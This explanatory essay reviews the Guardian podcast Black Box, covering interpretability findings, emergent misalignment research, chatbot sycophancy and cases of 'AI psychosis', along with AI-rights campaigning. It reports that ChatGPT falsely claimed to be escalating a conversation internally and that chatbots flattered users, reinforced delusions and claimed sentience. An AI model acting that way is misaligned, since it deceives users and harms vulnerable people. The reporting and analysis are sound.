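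They also asked it to add 36 and 59. One path inside the network estimated the answer while another calculated the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Developers therefore can't rely on a model's own explanation of how it reached an answer.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to give bad answers on a narrow subject and found that it began giving malicious answers on others. They traced much of this to a pattern of activity that also appeared when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters. The answers got worse when the researchers strengthened the pattern and better when they weakened it.

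So "no idea" is wrong, although researchers still don't understand nearly enough. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even short prompts could take hours of work. Wang and colleagues knew that their model was misbehaving before they looked for the cause. To answer Yudkowsky, researchers would have to be able to examine a model and establish that it has no dangerous goal, and neither team can do that yet.

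### Whether Safi takes a side

"Shut it down?" presents two visions of the future. In one, Yudkowsky is right about the catastrophe, and in the other, people have overreacted to a new technology. Safi does not choose between them in the episode or in his launch statement. One listener who reviewed the series on Apple's page found it "pretty unbiased".

The publicity leans further towards Yudkowsky. In its blurb, the Guardian says that people are "finally listening to him" and asks, "But is it too late?" The question makes sense only if there is a disaster to prevent. Putting the episode last also gives his warning more weight than it would have had in the middle. But the stories of Hannah, Johnson and Williams do not depend on a machine that can outwit humanity.

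The two visions also don't cover every view of AI. In WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, from September 2026, the New Yorker writer Joshua Rothman discusses how accounts that maximise AI's power and accounts that minimise it both risk leading people to misunderstand what to do. Hinton has never fitted either vision well. In 2023 he thought AI might take over, but he wanted companies to spend far more on safety and did not think a halt was realistic. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it.

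## The Chatbots: what Safi went back to investigate in 2026

For the second series, Safi narrowed his subject from AI in general to chatbots. The Guardian released a trailer for The Chatbots on 27 August 2026 and all six episodes, about four and a half hours in total, on 3 September. That evening Safi discussed the subject before an audience in London with Ian Sample and Madeleine Finlay of the Guardian's Science Weekly podcast, and the Guardian released an 82-minute recording ten days later. By then he was no longer hosting Today in Focus.

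Safi gave his reasons for returning in a statement printed in InPublishing's *The Guardian confirms new season of Black Box*. He "started investigating why some people were being led down strange rabbit holes" by chatbots, and came to think their delusions were part of something larger. By one measure, he said, chatbots had become the biggest provider of mental health advice in the United States. He also cited a survey in which two-thirds of young British people took emotional problems to a chatbot before a person.

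The American figure probably comes from a 2025 survey of 499 chatbot users with mental health conditions, about half of whom had used a chatbot for support. Scaled up to the whole country, that is a huge number of people, but it includes those who asked only once about a panic attack, which is not comparable to seeing a therapist every week. The British figure measures whom people tell first, so a teenager who tells a chatbot may still tell a friend later.

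Safi also said he felt the social shift was "so far unexplored". That overstates the case for the delusions, which newspapers had covered for more than a year, but it is a fairer description of the everyday uses that fill two of his episodes.

Safi's view of AI seems to have changed mainly in scope. The 2024 series covered AI in many parts of life, and by 2026 he was focusing on just one of them, people's attachment to chatbots. He still doesn't say whether the change is good or bad. Kings Place's notice for the live event, *The Guardian Science Weekly x Black Box*, is gloomier, calling the delusions "only the most extreme edge" of a technology that is quietly changing how people think.

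### People who believed they had made a discovery

In the first episode, "Spirals", Safi travels to the United States to meet two people who have been on what the Guardian calls "weird journeys" with their chatbots. The Guardian says hundreds of others have come to believe that they made extraordinary scientific discoveries with a chatbot, that their AI has "awakened", or that it is leading them to a higher spiritual realm. People often call this AI psychosis, which is not a clinical diagnosis.

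"Hundreds" is about right for the number of people who have come forward. The Human Line Project, a support group set up by a young Canadian, Etienne Brisson, had collected 376 accounts by spring 2026, according to Anima Felix's web page *AI Psychosis*. Michigan Public (2026) describes a peer-support group on Discord, whose moderators stress that it does not replace therapy. Its members typically spent hours in rambling conversations with chatbots that kept affirming them. One member, James, thought he was talking to a digital god and said he "got dopamine from every prompt".

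The best-documented case is Allan Brooks, a Canadian who asked ChatGPT a harmless question about pi in May 2025. Over the next three weeks he sent it about 7,000 prompts in 300 hours, or roughly 14 hours a day, according to White Coat, Black Art's *The human face of 'AI psychosis'*.

In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler analysed the transcript, which is longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realised this was false, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the matter internally, which Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, found was also false.

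### How agreement can build a delusion

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when that makes its answers less accurate. It comes partly from the same training on human ratings that makes chatbots considerate, because raters often also prefer answers that agree with them.

Simple arithmetic shows why this can mislead even a fairly sensible person. Suppose a man thinks his idea about prime numbers has a 1% chance of being a breakthrough, or odds of 1 to 99. He shows it to a mathematician who approves 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones. Her approval multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 99, or about 8%. If three such mathematicians approved it independently, he could be 88% confident.

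A chatbot that approves 90% of good ideas and 90% of bad ones gives him no information, so he should stay at 1%. But if he trusts it as he would trust the mathematician, and counts each compliment as new evidence, he will reach 88% after three replies.

Long conversations make this worse, because the network writes each reply as a continuation of what came before. After a hundred pages in which a misunderstood genius and a loyal assistant uncover a secret, another page of the same story is a likely continuation. If the user asks whether any of it is real, the network's answer is also part of the story. Brooks asked for this kind of reassurance dozens of times. He stopped believing his theory after describing it to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which hadn't seen the earlier conversation and told him the theory was almost certainly wrong.

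Meanwhile, the user may be losing other checks on their beliefs. Someone who chats for 14 hours a day sleeps less and sees fewer people, and lack of sleep can itself cause strange beliefs. Friends who object may seem less understanding than the chatbot.

The philosopher Lucy Osler, whose work McGill University discusses, points out that people can hallucinate with chatbots, in addition to chatbots hallucinating at people by inventing facts. In the arithmetic above, the chatbot gives the man confidence in his own idea, and neither would have produced the delusion alone.

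### What 19 people's chat logs contain

A team led from Stanford University tested this picture against the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many came from a support group, and others had appeared in news stories. The logs contained 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. The team listed 28 things to look for, such as a declaration of love or a suicidal thought, then used an AI model to label the messages and checked its labels against human judgements.

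Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and most of their messages contained some form of sycophancy. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026), an article on the news site Futurism, reports that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs.

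This is good evidence that the conversations in Safi's first episode are not just how distressed people remember them. It also fits the explanation based on long conversations, because declarations of love and claims of sentience were much more common in longer ones. But the researchers say these topics could be either a cause or a result of longer conversations.

The study can't show how common such spirals are, because the team chose people who had already come to harm. It also had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that many people who never become deluded receive just as much flattery. If they do, sycophancy alone can't explain why these 19 people became deluded. The sample probably misses some of the worst cases, because people who are still deluded are unlikely to join a support group for former believers, and those who died could not volunteer.

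### Jon Ganz and Gemini

The second episode, "14 days", is about one such loss. Jon Ganz had spent more than two decades in prison for a terrible crime committed when he was young. He had since married and was rebuilding his life in Virginia. In 2025 Google sent a prompt to his phone inviting him to try Gemini, which his wife, Rachel, believes changed their lives forever. According to Rolling Stone India's *He Grew Obsessed With an AI Chatbot* (2025), the couple were about to move to a nicer home when his life fell apart. He went missing near the Eleven Point River in Missouri, aged 49.

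The Guardian is right to present the link with Gemini as Rachel Ganz's belief. She saw her husband change and knows more about it than any outsider. But he was also in the middle of a big move and had lived with more strain than most people, and nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot.

In another case, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who died by suicide, sued Google in March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Gavalas had started using Gemini for help with writing and shopping. His father alleges that Gavalas came to see the chatbot as his wife and set out to free "her" from digital captivity, a plan that included destroying a truck at Miami airport. Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times, but admitted that its models are not perfect.

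Even if Google is right about the referrals, they may not have been enough. If the chatbot gave Gavalas a crisis number and then went back to playing the captive wife, he may have believed the role-play instead.

### How common it is, and whether chatbots cause it

In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill, because it covers only signs that appear in a week's messages and doesn't separate old illness from new. About 0.4% of people have a psychotic disorder at any given time, nearly six times OpenAI's percentage, so a chatbot this widely used would receive many messages from people with psychosis even if it had no effect on them.

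Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the medical records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose use of chatbots seemed to have harmed them, most often by strengthening delusions. The number is small, but doctors were not routinely asking about chatbots, and the search covered only people already in psychiatric care.

Some people have no such history. The Pulitzer Center reported on a man named Jim who had never had psychosis or mania before he began talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, although his life was chaotic in other ways. Doctors in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman, also with no earlier psychosis, who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. She had slept very little and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either might have contributed.

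The computer scientist Stevie Chancellor said in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that "AI can spark the downward spiral", but that it does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far. It leaves the companies with more responsibility than it may seem to, because many people are prone to delusions without knowing it, and many of them might never have become ill without a trigger.

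"Psychosis" may also be the wrong word for many of the cases. It usually covers hallucinations and disorganised thinking as well as delusions, but the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues found mostly delusions when they reviewed published cases. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist, told the Pulitzer Center that people have long had delusions about machines, but that "for the first time the delusions are now happening with the machines". On The Thinking Mind Podcast, Pollak said that researchers have not really mapped the effects on mental health.

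Some headlines have made stronger causal claims than this. *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026) is about design features that "may reinforce" delusions. In October 2026, Dupré wrote about a paper arguing that heavy chatbot use "can be linked to" severe harm, including suicide, under a headline that described chatbots as apparently "causing" it.

### ELIZA and the wish to confide

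The third episode, "Happy Accident", looks for the origins of all this in the first chatbot, ELIZA, which the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's words into questions. If someone typed "I am unhappy", the program matched the words "I am" and put the rest into a stock phrase such as "How long have you been unhappy?", without any representation of what "unhappy" meant. When nothing matched, it could reply "Please go on".

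Weizenbaum asked his secretary to try ELIZA. In an archive clip on the podcast 99% Invisible, he recalls that after two or three exchanges she asked him to leave the room. She had watched him build the program and knew what it was. Others also told it intimate things, and Weizenbaum later wrote that brief contact with ELIZA "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

That was probably unfair to his secretary. People who keep diaries don't believe the paper understands them, and they don't want their boss reading over their shoulder either. A program that asks questions and never looks bored or shocked lets people say things they have told nobody. ELIZA shows that people will confide in a machine that barely works, but it wasn't built to make people like it and could not flatter anyone for 300 hours. Modern chatbots can, and on this the episode's notes cite Amelia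 Miller's interviews with the engineers, managers and executives who make them.

### A "strange experiment"

The Guardian's description of "Happy Accident" ends by calling the result "a strange experiment we are all living through", whether people know it or not. The phrase is fair in some ways, because companies released chatbots to hundreds of millions of people before anyone knew how months of conversation would affect them, and those people did not knowingly agree to a test.

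Companies also run actual experiments, giving some users a new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Before OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, some of its expert testers felt that something was off, but the users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The update made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days.

But a good experiment has a comparison group, and the spread of chatbots mostly lacks one. Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), argues that the harm a chatbot does depends on what it replaces. Talking to one at two in the morning may do a lonely man good if he would otherwise lie awake, but may not if he would otherwise talk to his sister. Surveys of how many people confide in chatbots, including the two Safi cites, don't distinguish these cases. Calling the spread of chatbots an "experiment"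 may therefore be too hopeful, because it implies that people will eventually learn the result.

"All" is even less accurate, since billions of people don't use chatbots. But Rachel Ganz didn't have to use one for it to affect her life.

### The people chatbots may have helped

In "Life Raft", the fourth episode, Safi tells of a woman struggling to leave a relationship and a man desperate to stop drinking. The title suggests rescue, and their stories come closest in the new series to the comfort that Hannah and Lee Johnson found in 2024.

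The woman's case shows why sycophancy is hard to judge from outside. A chatbot hears only one side of a relationship. If her partner is cruel and her friends keep telling her to be patient, a chatbot that takes her side may be the first to say what she needs to hear, but the same reply could end a relationship worth keeping if two decent people are just having a bad year. In experiments, Stanford researchers found that people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering chatbot became more certain they were right and less willing to make up, and that they trusted the flattering chatbot more.

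A chatbot has the advantage of being available whenever the man has a craving. Heavy drinkers can have seizures if they stop suddenly, though, so a good reply would tell him to see a doctor before encouraging him. There is some evidence that a carefully built chatbot can help with mental illness. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults, those who used one called Therabot for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. But Therabot was made for treatment and researchers watched its conversations for danger, so the trial is much weaker evidence about ChatGPT or Gemini.

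The fifth episode, "The Line", presents five stories as five answers to where people should stop. The Guardian's examples include getting through a break-up, drafting a difficult text message and doing one's work. Judging by the worst cases, these tasks can't be sorted into safe and unsafe ones. Brooks began with a question about mathematics, and Gavalas with shopping. The number of hours a user spends with a chatbot is probably a better warning sign, as is whether the user still talks to anyone who might disagree.

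### The Double Six ranch

Most of the series is about how chatbots affect people. In the last episode, Safi visits Michael Samadi, a millionaire businessman, at his ranch in rural Texas and spends an afternoon meeting him and his chatbots. Samadi is planning a campaign to protect AI systems and promote their welfare, which the Guardian calls "a new kind of civil rights movement". He had already founded a campaign group, the United Foundation of AI Rights, with a chatbot called Maya.

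Serious philosophers think that some future AI systems might be able to suffer, and Anthropic employs people to study the question. A person can hold that view without believing that any particular chatbot has awakened, which is one of the delusions in the first episode.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects it. "We should not treat models as though they have feelings," he wrote in September 2026, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). He argues that the evidence doesn't justify giving models rights, and that doing so would make AI harder to control. The concern about control is a good reason for caution about rights, but it has no bearing on whether a machine can suffer.

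Talking to Samadi's chatbots can't settle that either, because they can describe feelings whether or not they have any, just as Bing could ask how Lee Johnson was doing without being concerned. The chatbots in the Stanford logs often presented themselves as sentient to people who were losing touch with reality. A company could train its chatbot to deny having feelings, which might protect some users, but the denials would be no better evidence than other chatbots' claims to have feelings.
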